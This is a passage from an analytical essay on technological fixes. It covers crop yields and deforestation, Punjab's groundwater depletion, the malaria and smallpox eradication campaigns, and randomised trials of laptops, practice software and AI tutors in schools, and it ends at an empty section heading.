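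Borlaug argued that higher yields protect forests because farmers can feed more people from the fields they already have. He calculated that at 1950 cereal yields, the world would have needed another 1.2 billion hectares to produce the harvest of 2000, as Bernard, Lambert and colleagues (2023) recount in *Impact of small farmers' access to improved seeds and deforestation*. His calculation assumes that people would have eaten the same amount at any price. But scarce grain would have become expensive, people would have eaten less (especially less meat), and farmers would have found other ways to raise yields.

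The opposing argument applies Jevons's reasoning to land. Better seeds make farming more profitable, so farming expands. As with energy, the result is rebound, or backfire if total cropland increases.

Villoria (2026), in *On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land*, explains that either can happen, depending on how far prices fall. People can only eat so much, so when the whole world produces more grain, the price drops by a larger percentage than sales rise. Farmers earn less and have less reason to plough poor land. A single region that sells to the world market barely affects the price. Its farmers keep most of the gain, and they clear more land if there is any to clear. Ignoring signs, the price elasticity of demand that a region faces is:

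E = [D + (1 − s) × C] / s

Here D is the elasticity of world demand, C is how strongly competing regions' supply responds to price, and s is the region's share of world output. Suppose D and C are both 0.5. For the whole world, s is 1 and E is 0.5, so better technology spares land. For a region with 5 percent of output, E is 19.5, so better technology leads to expansion. The switch from sparing land to expansion happens where E is 1, which with these numbers is when a region produces two thirds of the world's supply. Few regions come close to that share for any major crop, so backfire can be common locally even when the world as a whole saves land.

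In Brazil, the effect of growing two crops a year varied by region. On the agricultural frontier, where land was cheap to convert, the practice was responsible for 44 percent of new cropland, or 5.5 million hectares, according to research that Villoria cites. In long-settled farming areas, it had no significant effect on cropland.

To estimate the new seeds' net effect for the world, economists have to model a history without them, as Stevenson and colleagues did in 2013. They calculated how the seeds had changed crop prices, and then how farmers in 18 climatic zones would change the amount of land they used in response. They concluded that the seeds had saved 18 to 27 million hectares. That is about 2 percent of Borlaug's figure, though his covered all growth in cereal yields since 1950, including in rich countries. Their model assumed that new cropland could come only from pasture and managed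 forest, and it was based on the economy of 2004.

Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025) relaxed both assumptions in *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*. They simulated 1961 to 2015 on a grid of squares about 27 km wide, with a limit on the land available in each, and estimated that the seeds spared 16 million hectares (range 12 to 21 million). With the seeds, cropland grew more in many of the places that adopted them and less almost everywhere else, including Europe and North America. Both results depend on assumed price responses, but very different models led to the same conclusion, that the seeds spared land on balance but far less than Borlaug thought.

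Improved seeds can change the kind of land farmers clear even where the total area doesn't change. Bernard and colleagues ran a randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which households in 60 of 92 villages could buy improved seeds at a discount. Overall deforestation did not rise significantly. However, in villages where people had to travel to buy the seeds, and mostly bought rice, households offered the discount cleared an extra 0.11 hectares each of primary forest, land with no trace of earlier farming. The seeds needed more nitrogen, but fertiliser, which was part of the Green Revolution package, was hard to get. Households instead relied on the nitrogen-rich soil under old forest.

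Yield gains are therefore most likely to spare land when they are widespread and involve staple foods, and least likely when they involve an export crop grown at the edge of a forest. Even then, a government can prevent backfire by restricting clearance, much as a cap on fuel limits rebound in energy use. Global land savings may be shrinking regardless. Villoria reports that growth in agricultural productivity, counting all inputs, slowed from 2 percent a year in 2001–2010 to 0.45 percent in 2021–2023.

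### Punjab's falling water table

The Indian state of Punjab became a main source of the government's grain stocks. Its farmers grew about 0.2 million hectares of rice in 1960 and now grow about 3.2 million. They flood the fields in early summer, when the heat is greatest and the monsoon has barely begun. The canals cannot supply enough water, so farmers pump it from underground.

Matthew Rodell and colleagues at NASA reported in 2009 that Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan together lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2008. They measured the loss with a pair of satellites that can detect the slight weakening of gravity when groundwater disappears. India's Central Ground Water Board estimated in 2024 that users in Punjab extract 157 percent of what they could take each year without depleting the aquifer. It classed 115 of the state's 153 groundwater assessment districts as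 over-exploited. Users would have to pump about 36 percent less to stop the decline.

Falling water tables hurt small farmers first. A cheap surface pump works by suction, so it cannot lift water from more than about eight metres down. Once the water table drops below that, a farmer has to pay for a deeper well and a submersible pump, or buy water from a neighbour who has them.

### Why the policies have lasted

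As early as 1986, a committee under the economist S. S. Johl saw the problem and advised Punjab to move a fifth of its wheat and rice land to other crops, but the rice area has nearly doubled since then.

Punjab's farmers keep pumping water for rice partly because their electricity is free and partly because the government guarantees the price of rice. The state has supplied farmers with free electricity since 1997, apart from an interruption between 2002 and 2005, so another hour of pumping costs them nothing. Government agencies buy almost all the rice they bring to market, but relatively little of the maize or pulses they could grow instead. A farmer who switches crops to save water therefore takes on more risk, and neighbours can still pump the water saved.

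Many people besides farmers now depend on the arrangement. Agents earn a commission on the grain, the state government charges fees on its sale, and the national government needs the grain for its food rations. DuPont could profit from giving up CFCs by selling the substitutes, but nobody in Punjab stands to make comparable profits from growing less rice.

Attempts at reform have mostly left the two incentives alone. A 2009 law banned farmers from transplanting rice before 10 June, so that the crop would get more of its water from the monsoon. The later harvest left farmers less time to clear the straw before sowing wheat, and many burned it. Balwinder-Singh and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the law had made the fires 39 percent more intense at their peak and moved them into November, when still air traps the smoke. Harm to people's lungs in Punjab and Delhi thus offset part of the benefit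 of saving water. In 2025 the state allowed transplanting from 1 June again.

Paying farmers to pump less is more promising, but the results conflict. A Punjab pilot that began in 2018 paid volunteers for electricity they did not use, and Archisman Mitra and colleagues found that participants pumped for fewer hours without losing yield. An earlier study by Ram Fishman and colleagues found no water savings from a similar scheme in Gujarat.

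In 2020 the national government passed laws that let traders buy grain outside the regulated markets. The laws left the guaranteed price in place, but farmers feared they would lead to its abolition and protested on the edge of Delhi until the government repealed them in late 2021. In 2024 the government offered to buy maize, pulses and cotton at guaranteed prices for five years from farmers who switched to those crops, but union leaders refused because they wanted a legal guarantee for all major crops. A pilot in 2025 offered Punjab's farmers 17,500 rupees a hectare to replace rice with maize, but it covered only 12,000 hectares, less than half a percent of the rice area. The state's budget for the year to March 2026 still set aside about 100 billion rupees for free farm electricity.

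Such policies can be reversed. Indonesia once paid most of the price of pesticides for rice. Heavy spraying killed the spiders that ate the brown planthopper, a destructive insect, while the planthopper itself became resistant. In 1986 the government banned 57 insecticides on rice, and by 1989 it had ended the subsidy. Rice production kept growing. Reform was easier there than it would be in Punjab, because the president did not have to win a free election and farmers lost little by giving up sprays that were making the pest worse. Punjab's farmers would lose income, so a reform probably has to compensate them. If the present electricity subsidy were paid as cash, it would come to about 24,000 rupees per hectare of farmland. Farmers would pay for their power out of that money and keep whatever they saved.

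### What redistribution could have done instead

Even on cautious assumptions, the gains from the Green Revolution were much larger than the known damage. The estimates of lives saved already account for local harm from chemicals. The fall in groundwater is serious, but it affects some regions much more than others, and the seeds contributed less to it than the decision to make water free and rice a low-risk crop in a dry state. India could have had most of the benefit while metering electricity and growing more of its rice in the wetter east.

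Critics have long argued that hunger is a problem of distribution, and that governments should have shared out land and food. Evidence from some famines supports this view. Amartya Sen showed that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was not exceptionally low, and that people starved because they could no longer afford food. During a severe drought in the early 1970s, the state of Maharashtra avoided famine largely by employing millions of people on public works.

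Over a longer period, sharing food equally would not have been enough. According to Brainerd and Menon, India's harvest of wheat and rice grew from 42 million tons in 1960 to 129 million in 1990, while its population nearly doubled. If the harvest had not grown, equal shares in 1990 would have given each person only about half the 1960 average. Farmers would have increased output somewhat without the new seeds, but they would hardly have tripled it.

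Land reform might also have raised output. West Bengal allows a comparison because, from the late 1970s, its government both strengthened sharecroppers' rights and distributed subsidised packs of seed and fertiliser. Abhijit Banerjee, Paul Gertler and Maitreesh Ghatak attributed about 28 percent of the later growth in the state's farm productivity to the tenancy reform. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee, using records from individual farms, attributed almost two thirds of the growth to the packs and much less to the reform. Local councils chose who received the packs, so even the seeds reached poor farmers partly through a change in who held power in the village.

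## Malaria eradication and smallpox eradication

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and gave up eradication as a short-term goal in 1969. In 1967 it intensified a campaign against smallpox that ended the disease within eleven years. The malaria campaign relied on the insecticide DDT, and the smallpox campaign relied on a vaccine. Both technologies were cheap and had already worked in some countries. Because the same organisation ran both campaigns, often in the same countries, comparing them helps to separate the effect of the technology from the effect of how it was managed.

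### The plan to end malaria with DDT

Mosquitoes carry the malaria parasite from one person to another, and many rest on house walls after feeding. Pyrethrum insecticides could kill them there, but only if someone sprayed every week. DDT stayed lethal for six months to a year, so teams could protect large rural areas.

The malariologist George Macdonald used a model to show why killing adult mosquitoes should work so well. A mosquito that bites an infected person can't pass the parasite on for roughly ten days. If 90 percent of mosquitoes survive each day, about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) live long enough to infect someone. If sprayed walls reduce daily survival to 70 percent, only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) live that long. Draining half the breeding pools, by contrast, would only halve the number of mosquitoes.

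*On the road to eliminate malaria in Sri Lanka* (Karunaweera, Galappaththy and Wirth, 2014) describes the four phases of WHO's plan. After preparation, teams would spray every house in the malarious areas for about four years, until transmission stopped. They would then stop spraying and spend three years finding and treating the remaining cases. Finally, the ordinary health services would take over and watch for new cases.

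The plan had a time limit because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT. Mosquitoes in Greece were already surviving it in 1951, and the plan's advocates wanted to eradicate malaria before DDT stopped working elsewhere. Critics doubted that eradication was possible in vast areas without health services. They also warned that people who had lost their immunity would be in more danger if spraying stopped. Nobody knew how to eradicate malaria in tropical Africa, and the programme left out much of the region.

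The malaria campaign provides unusually clear evidence that a technological fix can deter other action, because confidence in DDT led countries to drop other measures. According to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011), programmes stopped draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first their planners considered even antimalarial drugs redundant. International money went only to countries that followed the plan. Support for malaria research shrank, and few scientists trained in a subject that seemed about to disappear.

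### Sri Lanka from 17 cases to half a million

The programme succeeded in 25 countries, most of them islands or relatively rich, according to *The Global Health System*. Economic development may have helped in some. Sri Lanka, then called Ceylon, looked like another success. It had one main species of malaria mosquito and a good postal service for sending blood samples to the laboratory, and its people vividly remembered an epidemic that had killed about 80,000 people in 1934–35.

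The case counts below come mainly from WHO's *Sri Lanka free of malaria* (2017). The 1953 figure comes from *Malaria Control and Elimination in Sri Lanka* (Abeyasinghe, Galappaththy and colleagues, 2012), and the 1958 figure comes from *Contextualizing Public Health Interventions in Eliminating Endemic Diseases* (Wisden, Hewadikaram and colleagues, 2024).

| Year | Reported malaria cases | Control measures |
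|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 91,990 | DDT spraying, begun in 1945 |
| 1958 | 1,037 | Eradication programme begins |
| 1963 | 17 | Spraying stops in most areas |
| 1969 | 538,000 | Spraying has resumed; DDT resistance appears |
| 1978 | 71,176 | Malathion has replaced DDT |
| 1987 | 687,599 | Too few regional malaria staff |
| 1999 | 264,549 | Targeted spraying and mobile clinics |
| 2005 | 1,640 | Insecticide-treated nets added |
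| 2012 | 23 (caught locally) | Last local case, in October |

By the programme's own standard, Sri Lanka was right to stop spraying in 1963. WHO's experts had advised that spraying could end once there were fewer than 0.1 cases per 1,000 people a year. About 5 million people lived in the area that the later epidemic reached, so the threshold would have been about 500 cases. Sri Lanka had 17, and travellers had brought 11 of those from abroad.

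The number of cases was a poor measure of the risk of malaria. The mosquitoes and the climate had not changed, so a few undetected infections could start an epidemic once the DDT wore off. Surveillance was weakest in the jungle, where such infections were most likely. New cases appeared within months and teams sprayed the affected areas again, but the wider programme had already begun to disband. Between July and September 1967 the country reported 800 cases, an annual rate of 3,200. By 1969 the annual number was about 170 times as high. Nájera and colleagues write that the surveillance system had failed to react to four years of clear deterioration.

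Only 58 deaths were reported in the epidemic of 1967–68, because nearly all the infections were *Plasmodium vivax*, a less deadly species of the parasite. This species can also lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse, and Sri Lanka had shortened the anti-relapse drug course from 14 days to 5.

### Did resistance or neglect bring malaria back?

DDT resistance did not start Sri Lanka's malaria epidemic. Tests in 1967 and 1968 showed that DDT still worked there, and Wisden and colleagues date the first local reports of resistance to 1969. Resistance made recovery harder, because the country had to change insecticides, and mosquitoes later became resistant to malathion too.

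Money was a more immediate problem for many programmes. The United States had supplied more than 85 percent of WHO's special malaria fund but stopped contributing in 1963. In India, American-supplied DDT had helped reduce malaria from an estimated 100 million cases a year in the early twentieth century to about 100,000 in 1965. When the American commitment ended, India fell more than 30 percent short of the insecticide it needed, and by 1976 it had 6 million cases.

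*Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found 75 occasions since the 1930s when malaria returned after a programme had suppressed it. In published accounts, many of which named several causes, a weakened programme was a suggested cause of 68 resurgences, and resistance to insecticides or drugs was a suggested cause of only 24. The evidence was often thin, since only 45 of the 273 suggested causes came with a detailed analysis. But 27 of those 45 concerned weakened programmes, and only 3 concerned technical problems such as resistance.

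The review probably understates the importance of resistance. It covers only places where control had at first succeeded, so it leaves out any where resistance prevented success from the start. Resistance also created the deadline that made the plan fragile. A programme of indefinite spraying would have needed permanent staff and funding, whereas WHO's plan encouraged donors to think they could pay for a few years and leave.

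### A vaccine that survived the heat

WHO's member states agreed to a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox in 1958, but little happened for years. By 1966 the malaria programme had run into so much trouble that WHO's director-general doubted any disease could be eradicated. That year, a plan to spend $2.4 million a year on smallpox needed 58 votes and got 60 (Henderson and Klepac, 2013, *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*). D. A. Henderson, an American epidemiologist, led the intensified campaign.

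Vaccination against smallpox was more than 160 years old by then, but the usual liquid vaccine spoiled within days in the heat. In the 1950s Leslie Collier, of the Lister Institute in London, had developed a practical way to freeze-dry it. The powder withstood 37°C for more than a month, so vaccinators could carry it to villages without refrigerators.

Few of the laboratories then supplying vaccine made it well. WHO arranged for a Dutch and a Canadian laboratory to test samples, sent experts to help producers and published a manual. Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reports that the share of batches meeting the standard rose from 31 percent in 1967 to 76 percent in 1972 and 96 percent in 1976. The freeze-dried vaccine was a technical advance, but vaccinators could rely on it only because WHO had organised the testing.

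The bifurcated needle made vaccination cheaper and simpler. It held a drop of vaccine between its two prongs and used a quarter of the normal dose. A person could learn to use it in 15 minutes and vaccinate about 500 people a day, with a success rate above 95 percent.

### From vaccinating everyone to finding cases

WHO originally asked countries to vaccinate at least 80 percent of their people against smallpox. The mathematical basis for this target is that a disease should die out once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each case would infect if no one were immune. For smallpox, R was about 3.5 to 6, which gives a threshold of 71 to 83 percent.

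The formula assumes that immune people are spread evenly through the population. In Central Java in 1969, more than 95 percent of 23 million people had been vaccinated, so each case should have infected at most 0.3 others (6 × 0.05). The region still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. Elsewhere, teams kept raising their totals by revaccinating the same schoolchildren. The number of vaccinations had become a proxy that could rise without bringing eradication closer.

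The alternative was to find each outbreak and vaccinate around it. William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, showed that this could succeed without mass vaccination, and Henderson adopted it. According to *Smallpox*, staff isolated the patient at home, supplied food and hired a guard to stay day and night until the scabs fell off. They traced and vaccinated everyone the patient had met since falling ill, and also vaccinated the residents of villages within five kilometres.

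This worked only if teams heard of cases quickly. In India, reports moved slowly through a hierarchy of offices, and officials sometimes changed them. About 130,000 health workers therefore began searching villages, and eventually houses, in periodic ten-day sweeps. The first searches found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. India had its last case just over 18 months later. Workers also showed schoolchildren a picture of the rash, because children of 8 to 12 usually knew who was ill nearby. The world's last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

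### How much of the success was organisation?

| | Malaria | Smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Mosquitoes | None; it spread directly between people |
| Symptoms | Often a fever like many others, or none | A distinctive rash in almost every case |
| Immunity | Partial, and it fades | One successful vaccination protected for years |
| Resistance | Mosquitoes to insecticides, parasites to drugs | None to the vaccine |
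| Repeated work | Spraying every 6 to 12 months | Mostly searches, until the last case |

Smallpox was much easier to eradicate than malaria. A schoolchild could identify a case of smallpox, whereas finding malaria usually takes a blood test. Smallpox vaccination also kept protecting villagers after the team left, while houses sprayed to kill malaria mosquitoes had to be sprayed again within a year.

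Henderson nevertheless said that success took "perhaps 10% technical skill and 90% organization and leadership". There is good evidence that organisation mattered, since smallpox persisted for years after the freeze-dried vaccine became available. Henderson reported that most affected countries spent little more on eradication than they had been spending on control. International contributions totalled only about $100 million between 1967 and 1979, including donated vaccine. As with CFCs, self-interest helped, since the United States alone was spending $140 million a year to keep smallpox out.

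The malaria campaign was well organised too. WHO employed 500 to 600 specialists on it, and national malaria workers earned more than other health staff. But managers had to follow a standard plan, which Henderson compared to a military operation conducted identically on every battlefield. Smallpox staff could try different methods, and WHO changed its advice when the results came in.

The 90 percent figure is a manager's impression, and most published histories of the campaign come from senior Americans and Europeans who took part. Henderson's other judgements give more weight to the technology. He considered a reliable, heat-stable vaccine even more important than case-finding, and pointed out that Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had case-finding programmes. In 1980 he said that no other disease was then suitable for eradication. If organisation were 90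 percent of the task, a team that had just eradicated smallpox should have been able to eradicate another disease. Good management was necessary, but it succeeded because smallpox was visible and the vaccine lasted.

DDT and the smallpox vaccine both nearly satisfy Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules. DDT interrupted transmission directly, blood tests could show the result, and chemists had a standard product to improve. The rules do not cover how long the effect lasts or whether the target can evolve, which were the two main technical differences between the campaigns.

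### Has opposition failed to stop vaccination?

Sarewitz and Nelson claimed that opponents had never stopped the advance of vaccines. Smallpox eradication supports their claim, though some vaccination teams overcame resistance by force. An epidemiologist who worked in Bangladesh recalled that "people were chased and, when caught, vaccinated", and that teams broke down locked doors. The usual account of vaccination as a voluntary, uncontroversial technology leaves out the coercion these villagers suffered. Vaccinating around outbreaks also meant that the campaign needed fewer people's consent.

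Measles is a harder test because each case can infect 12 to 18 others, which puts the herd immunity threshold at 92 to 94 percent. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), measles vaccination among American kindergartners fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.5 percent in 2024–25. The CDC confirmed more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, and three people died. It had counted more than 900 further cases by mid-February 2026. As in Java, unprotected people were clustered in places that the average did not show. The largest outbreak of early 2025 centred on Gaines County, Texas, where only about 82 percent of kindergartners were vaccinated. Canada had more than 5,000 cases in 2025 and lost its official measles-free status that November.

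Opposition to vaccines explains only part of the world's shortfall in measles vaccination. WHO and UNICEF estimate that 84 percent of children received a first measles dose in 2024 and 76 percent a second, and many of the children who missed doses live amid war or far from a clinic. But in the United States, more parents have been claiming exemptions from school vaccine requirements, and vaccine critics have gained power in government. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

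The claim is therefore true but less reassuring than it sounds. Opponents have not stopped measles vaccination, and more than nine in ten American children still get the vaccine, but a fall of a few percentage points can be enough for outbreaks to return. Pielke suggests in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that support may weaken partly because vaccines have worked so well that few parents have seen the diseases they prevent.

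Sarewitz later argued that vaccines are a poor guide to other technologies. *The Vaccine Exception*, his early 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, calls them "an exception, not an exemplar". It contrasts them with the face mask, whose benefit depends on the material, how people wear it and how close they stand to others. Fixes for most public problems are more like masks than vaccines, so the essay is a useful warning against generalising from smallpox. But Sarewitz also wrote that vaccines were special enough to trump politics, and events since then have counted against that claim.

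### Malaria today

Malaria now has vaccines too, but they lack most of the qualities that made the smallpox vaccine exceptional. WHO recommended the first, RTS,S, in 2021 and a second, R21, in 2023. Children need at least four doses, and protection is partial and fades. In a large trial, four doses of RTS,S prevented about a third of malaria cases over four years. That protection is still valuable where malaria is common. When Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced RTS,S in pilot areas, deaths among children of eligible age fell by about 13 percent.

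WHO estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. allAfrica (2026) reports 282 million cases that year, nine million more than in 2023, with 94 percent of all cases in Africa. Mosquitoes in most affected countries can survive pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets. Parasites with partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of standard treatment, have appeared in several African countries.

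Funding is once again uncertain. In 2012 the head of WHO's malaria programme wrote in *Relegating malaria resurgences to history* (Newman, 2012) that the greatest threats were "not biological, but financial". Resistance and the shortage of money have both become more serious since then. Malaria programmes received about $3.9 billion in 2024, less than half of what WHO said they needed. The Global Fund's *Results Report 2026* (2026) describes abrupt international cuts to health funding in 2025. Cases in southern Africa have risen over the past two years, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026).

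Some countries are still making progress. Burkina Faso reported 32 percent fewer malaria cases in 2025 than in 2024 and a fall in deaths from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). One year's figures may partly reflect the weather or changes in reporting. Sri Lanka's success has lasted longer. It eliminated malaria after a civil war, using targeted spraying, nets and prompt treatment, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2016. Travellers brought in 180 cases between 2013 and 2015, but none led to local transmission. The country was still testing the blood of about 5 percent of its people each year to keep malaria from returning.

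## Computers and AI tutors in schools

In 1966 Weinberg suggested that cheap computers could improve elementary teaching without first improving the teachers. Schools have since tried laptops, practice software and, since 2023, AI tutors that can hold a conversation. Children who were simply given a computer have usually learned little mathematics or reading from it. They have learned more where adults decided what they would do with the technology and set aside time for it.

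### Laptops in rural Peru

One Laptop per Child, a non-profit organisation that Nicholas Negroponte of MIT launched in 2005, persuaded governments to buy cheap, sturdy laptops for primary school pupils. Its promoters expected children to learn largely by exploring, so the plan required little from teachers. More than 40 countries took part. Peru's government began sending the laptops to rural schools in 2009 and chose some of the schools by lottery, so researchers could compare them with similar schools that did not receive laptops.

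The programme increased the number of computers in its schools from about one for every eight pupils to more than one each, and pupils used computers much more. But after 15 months, Julian Cristia and colleagues found no effect on achievement or enrolment (VoxDev, *One Laptop Per Child*). *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) used ten years of official records from 531 schools. It found no significant effect on academic performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university, and some evidence that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils became better at using computers, but their general cognitive skills did not improve. Teachers received some training, but it didn't improve their digital skills, and they used technology in lessons only a little more than before.

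Few technological fixes have been tested this well, with random assignment, hundreds of schools and a decade of results. The results are strong evidence against the idea that access to a computer is enough. But the laptops came with little software linked to the mathematics or reading curriculum, and teachers had little guidance on how to use them, so the test doesn't show that computers can't teach.

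### Practice software that raised scores

Adaptive practice software sets a problem, checks the answer and chooses the next problem based on what the pupil got right. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that, in experiments, mathematics practice software has generally raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations.

A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely students' scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of students score within one SD of the average. A student in the middle who gains 0.10 SD ends up ahead of 54 percent of the original group, and one who gains 0.30 SD, roughly the average effect of human tutoring, ends up ahead of 62 percent. Gains of this size are normal in education. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the median effect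 of school interventions was 0.10 SD.

Software in Delhi did much better. Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues gave pupils free places by lottery at after-school centres that used it, and reported in 2019 that the places raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi within about five months. Many pupils were years behind the curriculum and found ordinary lessons too hard, but the software started from what they could already do. An assistant also taught them in small groups for half of each session, which may explain part of the gain.

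The Delhi centres controlled what pupils did and for how long, while the Peruvian programme mostly let the children decide. Extra time also matters. In a Gujarat trial that Leigh Linden reported in 2008, pupils who used a program after school learned more, but those who used it in place of ordinary lessons learned less. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* notes that gains from technology in developing countries often come from structured programmes that add teaching time.

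Schools may need help to provide that structure. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal argue in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that good software often disappoints because schools have technical problems, crowded timetables and doubts about whether it works. In their experiment in India, supervised in-school use of Khan Academy, a free collection of online lessons and exercises, produced large learning gains.

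### Toyama's argument that technology amplifies

In his 2015 book *Geek Heresy*, Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research lab in India, argued that technology amplifies the intentions and abilities people already have. A school with capable teachers, working equipment and motivated pupils can do more with computers, but a badly run school has little for them to amplify. Computers therefore cannot replace good teaching, and giving the same computers to every school will tend to widen the gap between strong schools and weak ones. If Toyama is right, Weinberg's proposal would help the neediest schools least.

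The results from Peru fit this argument, but those from Delhi fit it less well. Oreopoulos and Low note that adaptive software has had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching, which looks more like substitution than amplification. Toyama could reply that the Delhi centres brought their own capable staff. But unless someone measures a school's capacity before the computers arrive, a defender of the theory can explain any result afterwards. The theory's clearest testable prediction is that stronger students and schools will gain more.

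### A chatbot that helped with practice but not with exams

Older software could show only the hints that someone had written in advance. An AI tutor built on a large language model can discuss a student's particular mistake at almost no cost per conversation, but it can also do the student's work.

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested both possibilities with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. In class, the students practised mathematics they had already covered. One randomly chosen group could use a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, a second could use a version that had teacher input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

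According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, students with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better than the third group in practice but 17 percent worse in the exam. Students with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice and about the same in the exam. Practice scores were therefore a bad measure of learning. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

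The hints prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and make fewer mistakes, but this may only make students more tempted to copy from them.

Zhang (2026), in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth*, describes a similar pattern among 26,000 Chinese students. Those who used AI for homework scored a fifth lower on exams. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared users with non-users, and students who were already struggling may be more likely to ask AI for help.

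### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

Google DeepMind and its partner Fab AI tested a more structured use of AI in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Their technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks questions. Teachers planned the lessons and led the discussions, while students worked in pairs with Gemini. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours in total.

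Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with the other classrooms, with a reported margin of error of 0.20 to 0.31 SD. That is enough to move a student from the middle to the 60th percentile. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) equates the gain to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress. The gain in years is large partly because students there normally progress slowly, by about 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year on these figures. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports an American conversion in which 0.11 SD is about three months of learning, so the same gain would equal about seven months.

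The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that makes the product. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis. However, they tested the AI as part of a package that included new lesson plans and support for teachers, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI. Students who started with stronger mathematics gained most, as Toyama's argument predicts.

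### An optional tutor in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low ran a longer trial over two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two grades in each school to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Khanmigo gives students hints instead of answers. The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software.

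In a randomized trial of Khan Academy, scores rose by about 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because they had improved. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers this figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It's the better estimate of the program's effect on a student who stays in it, but the lower figures are more useful to a district deciding whether to adopt the program.

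Either way, the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 percent of the sessions where they got something wrong. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was ready for a keen student who wanted one, but "the issue is that most students don't use it that way."

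The program was still good value. It cost about $15 per student per year, or roughly $20 for each 0.1 SD gained. Human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars a year. At $3,000 for a gain of 0.3 SD, each 0.1 SD would cost $1,000. However, the $15 only covered an addition to sessions the district already staffed, so a school without such sessions would have to spend much more.

### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

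The University of Maryland built a study assistant on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and tested it before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. The researchers randomly chose half of the instructors to add the assistant to their courses.

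In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, with weaker statistical evidence. Students with access also participated much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

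These results are hard to interpret, because only about 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40 percent of those had just one session. If the assistant harmed only its users, an average loss of 0.29 SD among students with access would mean a loss of about 1.9 SD per user. A loss that large, often after a single session, is not believable, since it would drop a median student into the bottom 3 percent.

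Access might have affected the other students indirectly, if some took the assistant's arrival as permission to use other chatbots or some instructors changed their online activities. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching and grading may also have affected the results. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that many of the original paper's main claims are unsupported, and notes that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The trial is therefore a poor test of AI tutoring, though it is good evidence that students may ignore a tutor their university provides.

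*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, said the university had no clear findings and was holding back the wider release. This is how a staged rollout should work, since an ambiguous result from 30 instructors was a reason to find out more before involving the whole university.

### Why the results differ

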